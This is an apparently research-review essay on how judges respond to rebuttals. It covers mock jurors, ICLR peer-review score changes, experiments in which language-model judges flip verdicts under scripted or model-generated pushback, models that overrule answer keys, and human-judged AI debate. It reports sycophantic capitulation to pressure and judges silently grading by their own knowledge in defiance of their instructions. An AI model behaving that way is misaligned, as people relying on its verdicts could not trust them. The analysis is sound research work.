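Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison or lose a lawsuit because of their verdict, and many of them are students. Salerno and colleagues cite research that found negligible differences between students and other adults in most mock-jury studies, so using students may matter less than it seems. Leaving out deliberation may matter more, though Austin cites evidence that jurors rarely discuss expert testimony and that deliberation seldom changes verdicts much. In Salerno and colleagues' juries, by contrast, 41% of comments were about the experts, but their trial depended almost entirely on which expert to believe.

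Jurors may also trust science more because they hear it in court. Chorn and Kovera, quoted by Palo Alto University, observed that mock jurors were less critical of evidence in a trial than of the same kind of evidence outside one, as if they assumed that anything a judge admits must be valid. If a judge admits a doubtful study because the jury can weigh it, the jurors may therefore assume that the judge has already checked it.

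To learn whether jurors can tell sound attacks from unsound ones, researchers would need to attack strong studies as well as weak ones. In the cancer trial, for example, a lawyer could accuse an expert of giving the rats unrealistic doses. The accusation would be true of one study and false of the other, but equally detailed and confident. Only some juries would hear the expert's answer. If jurors can tell the difference, the false accusation should do little damage, at least once the expert has pointed to the actual doses. If they distrust any expert who is attacked, both experts should lose about the same amount of trust, and the answer should make little difference.

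The same design could test an alternative that Kovera describes and some courts in Australia and Canada use. The two sides' experts first write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. They then testify together about the disagreements and question each other. This might stop some unsound attacks from reaching the jury, since an expert would first have to defend them to another specialist.

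## Do expert reviewers change their scores when authors reply?

Reviewers for a machine-learning conference do similar research to the work they review, so they can usually check the science, which jurors mostly can't. They also score a paper before its authors reply. Records from several conferences show that most of these scores don't change after the reply, and that the other reviewers' scores predict a change better than measurable features of the reply do. We can't tell from the records whether the reviewers who kept their scores should have changed them.

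### From first review to final score

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, so researchers have studied it most. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes its review process. Three or four reviewers each write an independent review and give the paper an overall score. The conference then shows the reviews to the authors and the other reviewers. The authors write a rebuttal and may exchange several messages with each reviewer. Afterwards the reviewers discuss the paper and settle their final scores, and the senior researchers who run the conference decide whether to accept it.

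This makes ICLR a natural place to test whether reviewers change their scores when challenged. Reviewers are trained to follow a technical argument, but they also have a reason to defend their first score, because the authors and the other reviewers have seen it. However, reviewers see one another's reviews before the rebuttal arrives, so one who changes a score may be responding to those reviews or to the rebuttal.

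### How often scores move

Outsiders can normally see only the final scores, because ICLR's website overwrites the initial ones. For *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) saved the initial scores when the reviews came out in 2024 and 2025, then compared them with the final scores. Their data cover about 74,000 reviews of 19,000 papers.

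| Score after the rebuttal | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81% | 75% |
| Higher | 17% | 23% |
| Lower | 1% | 1% |

These figures include withdrawn papers. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, reanalysed the same records without them and found that 77% of scores stayed the same in 2024 and 69% in 2025. Even so, ICLR reviewers changed scores more often than reviewers at the 2016 meeting of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, who changed only about 10% of them.

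Many ICLR reviewers also never joined the discussion, including about half in 2025. Kargaran and colleagues' figures imply that about 40% of those who took part that year raised their score, compared with 35% in 2024. Some may have posted only to announce the higher score, so these percentages probably overstate how persuadable engaged reviewers are. But some of the unchanged scores must come from reviewers who never considered the reply.

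The changes matter more than you would expect from their number, because most involve borderline papers. The most common change on ICLR's scale of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 was from 5, just below the standard for acceptance, to 6, just above it. Nearly 20% of the papers ranked in the top 30% before the rebuttal dropped out of it afterwards. ICLR accepts slightly more than 30% of papers, so if scores alone decided acceptance, about 6% of all submissions would have lost a place and another 6% would have gained one. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a scale with half-points, where 65.6% of half-point changes fell at a boundary that could affect the decision.

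In both years, ICLR accepted more than half of the papers whose scores rose and at most one in eight of those whose scores stayed the same. This doesn't show that the higher scores caused the acceptances, because a reviewer may raise a score to match a decision that already seems likely.

The average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper also shrank by 9% to 10%. In 2025, it fell from about 1.46 points to 1.33. The gap shrank by more than 40% for papers that ICLR picked for talks, its highest honour, but by only 6% to 7% for rejected papers.

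### What the first review already predicts

Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, followed 73,000 reviews from the same two years to find out how well the first reviews predicted score changes. In one test, they removed the scores and had a language model guess them from the text. Reviewers later raised their scores 31.9% of the time when the text read as more favourable than the score, compared with 8.3% when it read as less favourable. Some reviewers apparently had a higher opinion of a paper than their score showed, and may have needed little persuading.

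Louis and colleagues then tried to predict which scores would change in 6,705 reviews where author and reviewer had engaged with each other. They measured their predictions by AUC (area under the curve). If we pick at random one review whose score changed and one whose score didn't, the AUC is the chance that the model rates the first as more likely to change. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC was 0.747 using only information from the initial reviews, and 0.804 after adding features of the exchange. With those features, the model ranked about six more pairs in every hundred correctly.

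Rebuttals could have a large effect despite this small gain. If every author wrote an equally good rebuttal, the text wouldn't help predict which scores changed, even if rebuttals caused every change. The gain could also exaggerate the effect, because the exchange includes reviewers' replies, and a reply like "this resolves my concerns" makes the new score easy to predict.

Louis and colleagues examined 44 features of exchanges, and 23 held up in a different year and with a different model. Most of the 23 were ways for a rebuttal to fail. Kargaran and colleagues similarly found that vague or evasive replies tended to go with unchanged scores, and clarifications backed by evidence with higher ones. One likely reason is that authors can lose a willing reviewer by dodging a question, whereas even an excellent answer can't save a paper that lacks an original idea. Authors may also be evasive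 because the reviewer has found a real flaw and they have no good answer, in which case the score shouldn't change.

### Are reviewers following one another?

In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) studied 3,870 reviews from the 2018 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Reviewers raised 245 scores, lowered 248 and left the rest unchanged. The researchers then built models to predict whether each reviewer would raise, lower or keep their score. On a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, always guessing "no change" got 0.30. A model given only features of the authors' reply, such as its length, politeness and precision, got 0.34. A model given only the reviewers' scores got 0.53, and adding the reply features raised that to just 0.54. The best predictor was the gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the other reviewers' scores.

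Gao and colleagues concluded that reviewers conform to one another. But their measures of the reply were crude, and a program's politeness rating doesn't measure whether the reply answered the objection. Reviewers can also learn from one another's comments. Gao and colleagues later acknowledged in *Additional Notes* that their data couldn't separate this from a mere wish to agree. They suggested an experiment that would show some reviewers only their colleagues' scores and others only the comments.

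*Rebutting Rebuttals*, in Communications of the ACM, judges rebuttals at the same conference more harshly. Reviewers changed 8% of scores even for papers whose authors hadn't replied, compared with 13% overall. The article estimates that perhaps 1% of submissions were accepted because of a rebuttal, and less than 4% at each of two conferences on human-computer interaction. The true share is probably higher, because the article counts a rebuttal as effective only if some reviewer moved further from the average first score. A reviewer who had misread the paper, scored it far below everyone else and then accepted the authors' correction would count as conforming to the other reviewers.

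Conformity alone can't easily explain the score changes at ICLR either. If reviewers only wanted to agree, high scorers should come down about as often as low scorers go up, as they did at ACL. Arbuzov and colleagues found that in 2025, reviewers raised 51% of scores that started more than 2.5 points below the other reviewers' average, but lowered only 5% of those that started at least 2.5 points above it. Authors argue only for higher scores, so their arguments may have some effect, or reviewers may prefer to be generous in a discussion that anyone can read. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite Louis's team, who found that reviewers raised 27.0% of scores when the authors had answered the review and only 2.7% when they hadn't. That gap is surely larger than the effect of answering, since authors are less likely to answer a review that looks hopeless. Some reviewers had also raised their scores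 within an hour of the reviews' release, when few authors could have replied.

Experiments give clearer evidence that other people's scores matter. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues showed reviewers invented scores from other reviewers, 47% changed their own. Experts can thus respond to an invented consensus, much as LLM judges do. Arbuzov and colleagues describe another experiment, in which evaluators of research projects lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Reviewers at ICLR show the opposite tendency, perhaps because authors can reply to them.

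In a randomised trial at a 2020 machine-learning conference, Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues tested the narrower idea that reviewers follow whoever speaks first. They varied which reviewer opened the discussion and found no evidence that this affected acceptance. The result does not rule out reviewers drifting towards the average of the scores.

Following colleagues would do no harm if it led reviewers to a better judgement. If rebuttals and discussion helped reviewers see a paper's merits, two committees judging the same papers separately should agree more afterwards than before. NeurIPS tested this with 882 papers in 2021. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before the rebuttals and discussion and 0.586 afterwards. A study of 65 medical grant proposals likewise found that two panels agreed no more after discussion than before. The NeurIPS result may understate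 the benefit, because some authors put more effort into their reply to one committee than to the other. But it provides little evidence that reviewers on the same committee come to agree because they see the paper more clearly.

Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated a conference in which reviewers learned nothing new. Each score had the same chance of changing as real scores with a similar starting position, regardless of the paper's quality. Quality here means what independent reviewers of a paper have in common, which could itself be mistaken. In the 2025 version, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about three-fifths of the real rise to 0.33. Yet only 57.7% of the papers that the simulated conference then selected were among the best 32% by quality, compared with 61.3% before any scores changed, so reviewers can agree more while choosing worse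 papers. The other two-fifths of the real rise could come from good arguments or from misleading rebuttals that won over several reviewers at once.

### Are unchanged scores mistakes?

If three-quarters of scores stay the same after the rebuttal, reviewers might be stubborn or the rebuttals might be weak. Suppose a quarter of the first scores are wrong. If reviewers correct all of those and leave the others alone, they have done perfectly, and 75% of scores stay the same. But 75% also stay the same if reviewers change a quarter of the wrong scores and a quarter of the right ones, without distinguishing between them. The records fit both cases because no one knows which scores were right. *How Effective is Your Rebuttal?* tries to infer causes from ICLR data with a statistical model, but its conclusions depend on the model's assumptions.

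One reason reviewers might keep a wrong score is anchoring, which means adjusting their first estimate too little when new information arrives. To test for anchoring, Liu and colleagues needed a rebuttal that clearly improved the paper and a way to know what score the improved paper deserved. They also had to make sure that reviewers weren't punishing the authors for the original mistake.

They recruited 108 researchers who had or were pursuing a doctorate and had recently published in computer science. Each met an experimenter on a video call and reviewed the same invented paper, about a tool for spotting untrustworthy products on shopping websites. As a cover story, participants were told that the study was about animated figures and other new media. The 54 people in the control group saw the main results in an animation, in which the tool raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point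 scale. The other 54 saw the animation frozen on its first frame, where the rating reached only 2.23.

The review form asked for comments on the animated figures. Reviewers who had seen the frozen version answered that the paper had none. The experimenter acted surprised, secretly repaired the web page and suggested reloading the paper. The animation then played, and the experimenter invited the reviewer to revise the review. Both groups had now seen the same paper, and the authors were not to blame for the glitch. If the reviewers anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below the control group's.

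| Average score | Frozen figure, first score | Frozen figure, revised score | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evidence for the paper's claims (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring. On average, the reviewers closed three-quarters of the initial gap in the overall score and all of the gap in the evidence score. By contrast, the false claim in the warehouse story still influenced readers after it was retracted.

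However, the experiment was too small to rule out anchoring. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a random member of the control group would give a higher score than a random member of the other group, counting ties as half. If the groups didn't differ, this would be 50%. For the overall score, it was 59% before the revision and 50% after it (margin of error 40% to 61%). That range includes 59%, so the experiment can't rule out that the whole gap remained. For the evidence score, it was 64% before the revision, and the range afterward was 38% to 59%. That rules out complete anchoring, but nearly two-thirds of the original gap could have remained.

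The frozen figure had lowered the overall score by only about half a point, and reviewers disagreed widely about the paper. Even if reviewers hadn't changed their overall scores at all, the experiment, with 54 people in each group, had only slightly more than an even chance of detecting that. If they had closed half the gap, reliably detecting the remaining half would have taken more than 400 people in each group.

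Of the 54 reviewers who saw the repaired figure, 39 (72%) kept their overall score and 28 changed no score, although the group's average ended up close to the control group's. So even if a conference's reviewers were updating correctly, 72% of overall scores could stay the same, about as many as at ICLR. The new evidence may not have mattered much to most reviewers' view of the paper. Some participants said they couldn't tell whether even the better result was impressive.

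The setting also removed much of what might make a real reviewer stubborn. Participants could revise their reviews without losing face because a web page had failed to load, whereas a conference reviewer may have to admit to the authors, in front of colleagues, that the first review was wrong. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out this social pressure because including it would also have brought in the influence of other reviewers.

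Their design could also be extended to test whether reviewers can tell a valid defense from an invalid one. Researchers could write a paper containing one real error and one sound step that looks wrong, and recruit specialists likely to object to both. The authors' reply would defend one of the two, chosen at random, with equal length and confidence in either case. Half the reviewers would also see scores from colleagues. A separate group would read the paper with the explanation already included, to show what the scores should be after the reply. Reviewers who weigh the argument should raise their scores when the authors defend the sound step and leave them unchanged when the authors defend the error. If scores rose about equally in both cases, expertise would be giving reviewers little protection against a confident reply.

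## Do language-model judges yield to argument or to pressure?

Experiments show that language models respond both to the content of an argument and to the mere fact that someone objects. They usually give up wrong verdicts more readily than right ones, but the difference is seldom large enough to make an accurate judge more accurate. These responses are easier to study in models than in conference reviewers, who can ignore the authors' reply, because a model answers every message and researchers can retry the same case with a reworded challenge as often as they like.

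Early tests challenged models' answers without giving an argument. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues asked models a question and then replied "Are you sure?" Accuracy fell by 5% to 25%, according to *Jagged Judges*. Because the reply contained no evidence, evidence can't explain why a model would then drop a right answer.

Around the same time, Ethan Perez and colleagues documented sycophancy systematically, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced it to training on people's ratings of chatbots' answers. Most of this research tested models as assistants, whose job is to help the user. We might expect a model to resist pushback better when its job is to judge a case.

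### Nine judges under challenge

The Meta researchers gave nine models 14 judging tasks. In most, the model decided whether a text was harmful or toxic. In the others, it decided whether a human or an AI had written a passage, or whether a chatbot had hedged or refused when asked about politics. Half the tasks had two possible verdicts, and the rest used a five-point scale, where a verdict generally had to move at least two points to count as a flip.

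Each judge first ruled without any challenge, and the researchers compared its later verdicts with that baseline. The scripted challenges included mild doubt, a counterargument, a counterargument credited to an expert with 15 years' experience, and arguments from three invented reviewers. Each challenge lasted ten turns. In the hardest test, another model saw the whole conversation and wrote each new message to attack the judge's latest reasoning.

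| Challenge | Two-way verdicts flipped after 1 turn | After 10 turns | Five-point scores flipped after 1 turn | After 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14% | 27% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Counterargument | 19% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| Counterargument from an "expert" | 22% | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Three invented reviewers | 32% | 44% | 22% | 40% |
| Model persuader | 31% | 55% | 10% | 45% |

In its summary, *Jagged Judges* reports flip rates of 25% to 71% under scripted pushback and 62% to 91% against a model persuader. The first range matches the two-way tasks under the most effective script, the one with three invented reviewers. Across all scripts and tasks, the average rate ran from 2% to 71%. The second range seems to count a verdict as flipped if any of three persuader models succeeded. Single persuaders flipped fewer verdicts. Claude 4.6 Opus, for example, flipped 47% of verdicts by models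 from other companies.

When the researchers asked again without saying anything new, the judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts. All these figures are at or above that range, except those for brief mild doubt on the five-point scale. But a judge that repeats its verdict when asked again may still change it under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent of the nine when asked again, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about 6% when asked again and only 7% after a single scripted challenge.

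In the table, a counterargument flipped two-way verdicts five points more often than bare doubt did on the first turn, and crediting it to an expert added only two more points. The invented reviewers added another eleven, but they supplied three arguments instead of one, so we can't tell whether the consensus or the extra arguments made the difference. By the tenth turn, repeated doubt had flipped slightly more verdicts than a repeated counterargument. Repeating "Are you sure?" adds no evidence, so the judges must have been responding to the persistence of the challenge or wavering.

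The grading scale also affected which way judges moved. Two-way verdicts tended to flip towards the stricter option, such as "unsafe", while five-point scores tended to drift towards leniency. The Meta researchers suspect this is partly because a judge can move gradually along a five-point scale but has to reverse completely on a two-way one. Whatever the cause, the strength of the arguments can't fully explain which way the judges moved.

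### Were the flips worse than random?

Five of the six datasets had known answers. On these, 56% to 63% of flips under scripted challenges changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one, as did 70% of flips under the model persuader. When only two verdicts are possible, a majority of such flips means that accuracy fell. The Meta researchers conclude that the judges' sycophancy consistently outweighed accurate reassessment.

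The figures don't support that conclusion about the judges' reasoning. If a judge is right 70% of the time and flips verdicts at random, 70% of its flips will be corrupting, because 70% of the verdicts it could flip are right. We can't tell whether a judge did better than random without knowing its initial accuracy, which *Jagged Judges* doesn't report in its text or appendices.

The persuader's results narrow the range. On the datasets with known answers, it flipped about 75% of verdicts on average. If 70% of those flips were corrupting, at least 53% of all the first verdicts must have been right and at least 23% wrong. The judges' starting accuracy would then lie between about 53% and 77%, provided that both figures count the same flips. By the accuracy formula, that range allows very different conclusions:

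| Share of first verdicts that were right | Corrupting share if flips were random | Flip rate of wrong verdicts relative to right ones, if 60% of flips were corrupting | The same, if 70% were corrupting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 70% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 75% | 2.0 | 1.3 |

If the judges started at 75% accuracy, they were twice as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one under scripted challenges, yet their accuracy still fell. If they started at 60%, they were equally likely to change either. The persuader's higher corrupting share doesn't necessarily mean that its arguments were more misleading. If a persuader flipped every verdict, the corrupting share would equal the judge's starting accuracy, so the share tends towards that figure as more verdicts flip.

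The researchers also tested each of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge, and found that a statistically significant majority of flips were corrective in three. They say that challenges reduced accuracy in the other 57. But with 100 cases per dataset, the true effect in some of those could easily be a small gain or no change.

For most datasets the researchers chose borderline cases, which makes the judges seem easier to sway than they would in ordinary use. When they repeated one safety task with a random sample, scripted challenges flipped 12% to 20% of verdicts instead of 18% to 29%. The persuader's success rate stayed at about 70%, so with enough effort it could apparently overturn clear verdicts as well as doubtful ones. Judges are presumably more accurate on ordinary cases, so challenges there are more likely to turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

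Disagreement among the nine judges before any challenge was the best predictor of which verdicts would flip, better than asking one judge the same question repeatedly. Disagreement among human annotators also predicted flips on one safety task, where the invented reviewers flipped 37% of verdicts when the annotators had split and 27% when they had been unanimous. The experiment can't show whether models give in more easily than people, because no human raters faced the same challenges.

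### The same argument with and without a challenger

The difference between a user's follow-up and a side-by-side comparison offers a more direct way to separate argument from pressure. Kim and Khashabi took their counterarguments from other models that had honestly reached a different answer, so nobody had written them to persuade. They also varied how much of the argument the first model saw. These are the averages for eight models:

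| What the model saw | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Full argument, as a user's follow-up | 66% | 45% |
| Full argument, side by side with its own | 56% | 31% |
| About half of the argument, as a follow-up | 52% | 34% |
| Only the other answer, formally worded | 32% | 16% |
| "The answer should be C" | 93% | 76% |

The side-by-side comparison produced nearly four-fifths as much switching as the follow-up, so much of the switching didn't depend on a challenger. The setting mattered far more for some models than others. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80% of its right answers in the follow-up and 43% side by side, while DeepSeek V3 abandoned 28% and 22%.

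The last two rows of the table show the effect of wording. Both messages supply an answer with no reasons, but the formal one is phrased as a request to consider that answer alongside the model's earlier analysis, while the casual one sounds like a correction. The casual version persuaded models more than three times as often, and overturned more right answers than even the full argument.

Better arguments persuaded more often. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the original reasoning and the rebuttal out of 25 in 319 cases. When the challenged model switched, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher on average. When it did not switch, the original scored 2.6 points higher. The scores varied widely within each group, so quality only moderately predicted whether the model would switch. The scorer was itself a language model, and may have favored the same features that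 persuaded the others.

Kim and Khashabi recommend side-by-side comparison for correcting a model, and it had the largest gap between the rates at which wrong and right answers were overturned. But the improvement is modest. At these rates, a full argument from a user raises accuracy only if the model is right on less than about 60% of the disputed questions. Showing the arguments side by side raises that limit to 64%. A model that was right on 80% of the disputed questions would lose accuracy either way.

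### Appeals to authority

In *Jagged Judges*, an expert's authority added little to the effect of a counterargument. Authority had much more effect in *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), which asked two older judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to choose the better of two chatbot replies. The judges changed only two of 200 verdicts when asked again and none after a neutral request to reconsider. But they changed 49% when a message argued for the reply they had rejected. The rate reached 74% for messages that appealed to experts who disagreed.

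Dutta and Moharir also report the baseline that the Meta study lacks. On the 86 of 100 pairs for which they knew which reply people preferred, the judges agreed with that preference 68% of the time before any challenge. When challenged, the judges reversed 45% of the verdicts that matched human preferences and 54% of those that didn't. As a result, 64% of the reversals were away from the human preference, slightly less than the 68% that random reversals would produce. At these rates, the judges' agreement with people would fall from 68% to about 55%.

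Every message in this test opposed the judge's verdict, so a judge that followed the message would look the same as one that just abandoned its position. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second version in which they chose the reply to argue for without regard to the verdict, so about half the messages supported it. A judge that followed the messages should more often have ended up choosing the reply the message argued for.

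The judges chose the named reply 49% of the time, compared with 51% after a neutral request, so the messages didn't draw them toward it. Yet the judges changed 19% of their verdicts, and 32% after appeals to authority. They must therefore have dropped roughly a fifth of the verdicts that the messages *supported*, and about the same share of those the messages opposed. Perhaps the judges treated any mention of dissenting experts as a sign of a mistake, regardless of which reply the experts favoured.

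This is some of the clearest evidence for the cue view, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Opposing messages overturned about half the verdicts in the first version and only about a fifth in the second, so the wording or some other detail must have differed between the two. The harm was also much smaller in the second version, where even appeals to authority lowered agreement with human preferences by only about three points.

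The judges' stated confidence gave little warning that they would change a verdict. It was always between 70 and 100 out of 100, even for verdicts they soon gave up. After changing a verdict, they usually wrote a new justification that shared little with the old one instead of identifying a mistake in it. Kim and Khashabi noticed something similar in their conversation logs, where the models seldom apologised and instead distorted or discarded their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer.

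Some of the changes were also easy to undo. In a sequence of challenges to 59 verdicts, 10% differed from the original after an expression of doubt and 39% after an appeal to authority, but only 19% after a further message that offered evidence. A judge that had changed its verdict for a good reason would presumably change it back only for a better one.

### Models that cling to their own answers

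Sycophancy alone can't explain how models respond to challenges, because models also hold on to answers for no good reason. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied both tendencies together in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked a model which of two numbers was a city's latitude, then told it what another model had answered and how often that other model was right, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

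The experiments also varied whether the model could see its own first answer. People remember what they have just said, but a researcher can hide a model's answer by replacing it with "xx" before asking again. The main experiments used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible.

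Seeing the answer gave Gemma no new information about the city. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, so Gemma apparently favoured the answer because it was its own. GPT-4o and an early reasoning model, o1-preview, also switched answers less often when they could see their first ones.

At the same time, Gemma overreacted to disagreement. An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-way question provides no evidence. Yet with its own answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not when such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above 77%. With an adviser who was right 70% of the time, the threshold was 96%. By Bayes' rule, a model that is 96% sure should still be 91% sure after hearing that adviser disagree. (Some switching was due to chance. Gemma changed about 12% of its hidden answers when the adviser gave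 no answer.)

Across all levels of accuracy, disagreement changed Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while agreement changed it by about the right amount. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this asymmetry doesn't fit a simple account of sycophancy, since a model that defers to others should overreact to agreement too. The adviser was also another model, not a user to please. Preference training could still have taught Gemma to treat any objection as a sign of error.

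These opposing tendencies complicate the comparison between follow-ups and side-by-side judging. In a follow-up, the model receives an objection, but also its earlier answer, presented as its own. If side-by-side judging weakens the model's tendency to keep that answer, it should make switching easier. Most models switched less in that setting, so the pressure of a user's objection may be stronger than the gap between the two settings suggests.

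Gemma responded to relevant information, but it gave the available evidence the wrong weight. It switched more often when the adviser was more accurate, and less often when it was more confident in its own answer. When the researchers replaced its first answer to an easy question about even numbers with a wrong one, it corrected the planted answer about three-quarters of the time.

### Judges that overrule the answer key

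A judge with an answer key has an explicit reason to set its own opinion aside. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models would do so. Each model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate's answer, with instructions to grade the candidate against the reference. In some cases the researchers had replaced the reference with a false one, so the instructions required the model to pass candidates who gave the false answer and fail those who gave the true one.

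On science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of candidate answers correctly with the original reference answers, but only 49.8% when the researchers replaced those references with unrelated answers of the same general type. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2%, well below chance, so it must often have graded from its own knowledge. The most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the reference.

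The models understood the task, since their accuracy hardly fell when the false reference matched a mistaken belief they already held. The failures were worse when the false reference named a famous person, about whom the model presumably knew more. Larger models weren't reliably better, and neither worked examples nor more detailed instructions solved the problem.

Because the swapped references were false, a judge that ignored them was often right about the facts and failed only to follow its instructions. Someone who had made a mistake in an answer key might be glad to hear about it, but a judge should report the mistake, not silently grade by a different key. Ignoring the key does harm when the key is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. For example, a judge might mark an answer wrong for correctly naming a president elected after the judge's training ended.

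Judges from the GPT-4o family gave up half their verdicts when a message opposed them, while GPT-4o overruled answer keys on settled science. Confidence could explain the difference. Choosing the better of two chatbot replies is often a close call, whereas a model may have seen a basic scientific fact thousands of times in training. In the latitude experiment, Gemma gave way almost every time below a certain level of confidence and abruptly began to resist above it. If judges in general behave like this, they will be most open to argument when they know least, which is sensible, but they will also be most open to pressure then.

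### Do reasoning models yield less?

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which gives them a chance to check an objection before accepting it. In *Jagged Judges*, only three of the nine judges ran with reasoning switched on. Averaged over all the challenges and tasks, those three kept 79% to 81% of their verdicts, while the other six kept 42% to 70%.

Most of that gap could reflect other differences between the companies' models. Comparing two versions of Grok 4.1 is more informative. The version with reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts, while the version without kept 65%. The reasoning version also changed more verdicts than any other judge when the researchers asked the same question again, so it wasn't simply rigid.

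Reasoning also seems to help with the opposite failure, overruling an answer key that the judge should follow. Lee and colleagues report that when the answer key for the science questions was false, Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points of accuracy in its ordinary version but only 14 in its reasoning version. GPT-5 lost at most three points on any dataset. A better explanation than stubbornness is that reasoning helps a model work out what the task requires and how much weight to give each piece of information, since more stubborn models should have overruled the answer key more often.

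But the evidence from related models comes from only two pairs, and developers have released newer models since. A version that keeps more of its verdicts may also be keeping more wrong ones, so to show that reasoning improves judgement under challenge, researchers would have to report separately how many right and wrong verdicts each version gives up.

### Separating the argument from the challenger

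Researchers can test whether a person gave way to an objection out of politeness by asking them again later. That test doesn't work on a model, which normally starts each new conversation with no memory of the last, so it would probably return to its first verdict even if the argument had been excellent. Researchers could instead put the argument into the new conversation and leave out the person who made it.

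To separate the effect of argument from that of pressure, researchers would start with cases that have known answers and write several messages for each. One would give good reasons for the right verdict, another would give bad reasons for the wrong verdict with equal length and confidence, and a third would support the right verdict with invented evidence. They would present each message to the judge in different ways. A user could object to the judge's ruling and give the argument as the reason, a user who expressed no opinion could pass on the same argument from someone else, or the argument could appear in the case file before the judge ruled. In other versions, a challenger would object without giving an argument, and in some of these the judge would know that the challenger is right only half the time.

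Judges that respond to argument should reach verdicts that depend on the reasons they receive and very little on how those reasons are delivered, whereas a user's objection should move judges that respond to pressure almost as far with bad reasons, or none, as with good ones. A judge that accepted invented evidence as readily as real evidence would be responding to the appearance of an argument, even if its verdicts became more accurate.

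Detecting a difference between flip rates of 40% and 30% would take about 350 cases in each group if every case appeared in only one version. That is more than three times the number in each of the Meta study's datasets. But a model can judge the same case in every version without remembering the others, which a juror can't do. Researchers could therefore identify which verdicts the argument changed when nobody objected, and which the objection changed when there was no argument.

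## Do people judge better when an AI critic or opponent speaks?

In most of those experiments, the language models acting as judges heard from one challenger at a time. In Irving and colleagues' debate procedure, the judge hears from two opposing advisers. In most experiments since 2023, people have judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. But much of the benefit seems to come from seeing both sides' evidence, and how much the rebuttals add is less clear.

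### How debate and consultancy work

Most of these experiments adapt a procedure that Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University used in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The question concerns a science-fiction story of several thousand words and has two possible answers, one of them right. Both debaters can read the whole story, but the judge can't see it. A debate then runs as follows:

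1. The judge reads the question and says how likely each answer seems.
2. Each debater writes an opening statement for one of the answers, without seeing the other's statement.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply in turn. They can quote short passages from the story, which the software marks as genuine.
4. After each round, the judge gives new probabilities and either stops or accepts a small penalty in points to continue.

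In consultancy, the comparison procedure, the judge questions a single adviser, who has also read the story and gets twice as much space per turn. A random draw decides which answer the adviser defends, so the adviser is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

That even split greatly affects how good consultancy looks. A judge who always believes the adviser will be right 50% of the time, but would be right 90% of the time if the adviser were. Michael and colleagues chose the even split to imitate the worst case of training AI systems on people's approval, which can reward answers that merely sound true. Their comparison shows how well debate protects a judge from a liar, but not whether people would judge better by holding a debate than by trusting a chatbot that is usually right.

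### Two early failures

The first human experiments found no clear benefit from arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories, and to pick up to three extracts as evidence. Then 194 online workers chose between the answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the extracts but not the arguments.

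The writers hadn't replied to each other, which might have explained the failure. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having other writers attack the existing arguments, with bonuses for persuading the judges. The researchers also picked 16 judges who had done well in a pilot and allowed them five minutes per judgement. With the story and both sides' extracts, the judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. When they also saw the arguments and counterarguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers rewarded abstaining more generously, the arguments again made no significant difference.

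In both experiments, the main comparison group already had the extracts that the opposing writers had chosen. The results therefore show that arguments and rebuttals added nothing to those extracts, but a debate might still help when it is the judge's only source of evidence.

### Gains from debates about a hidden story

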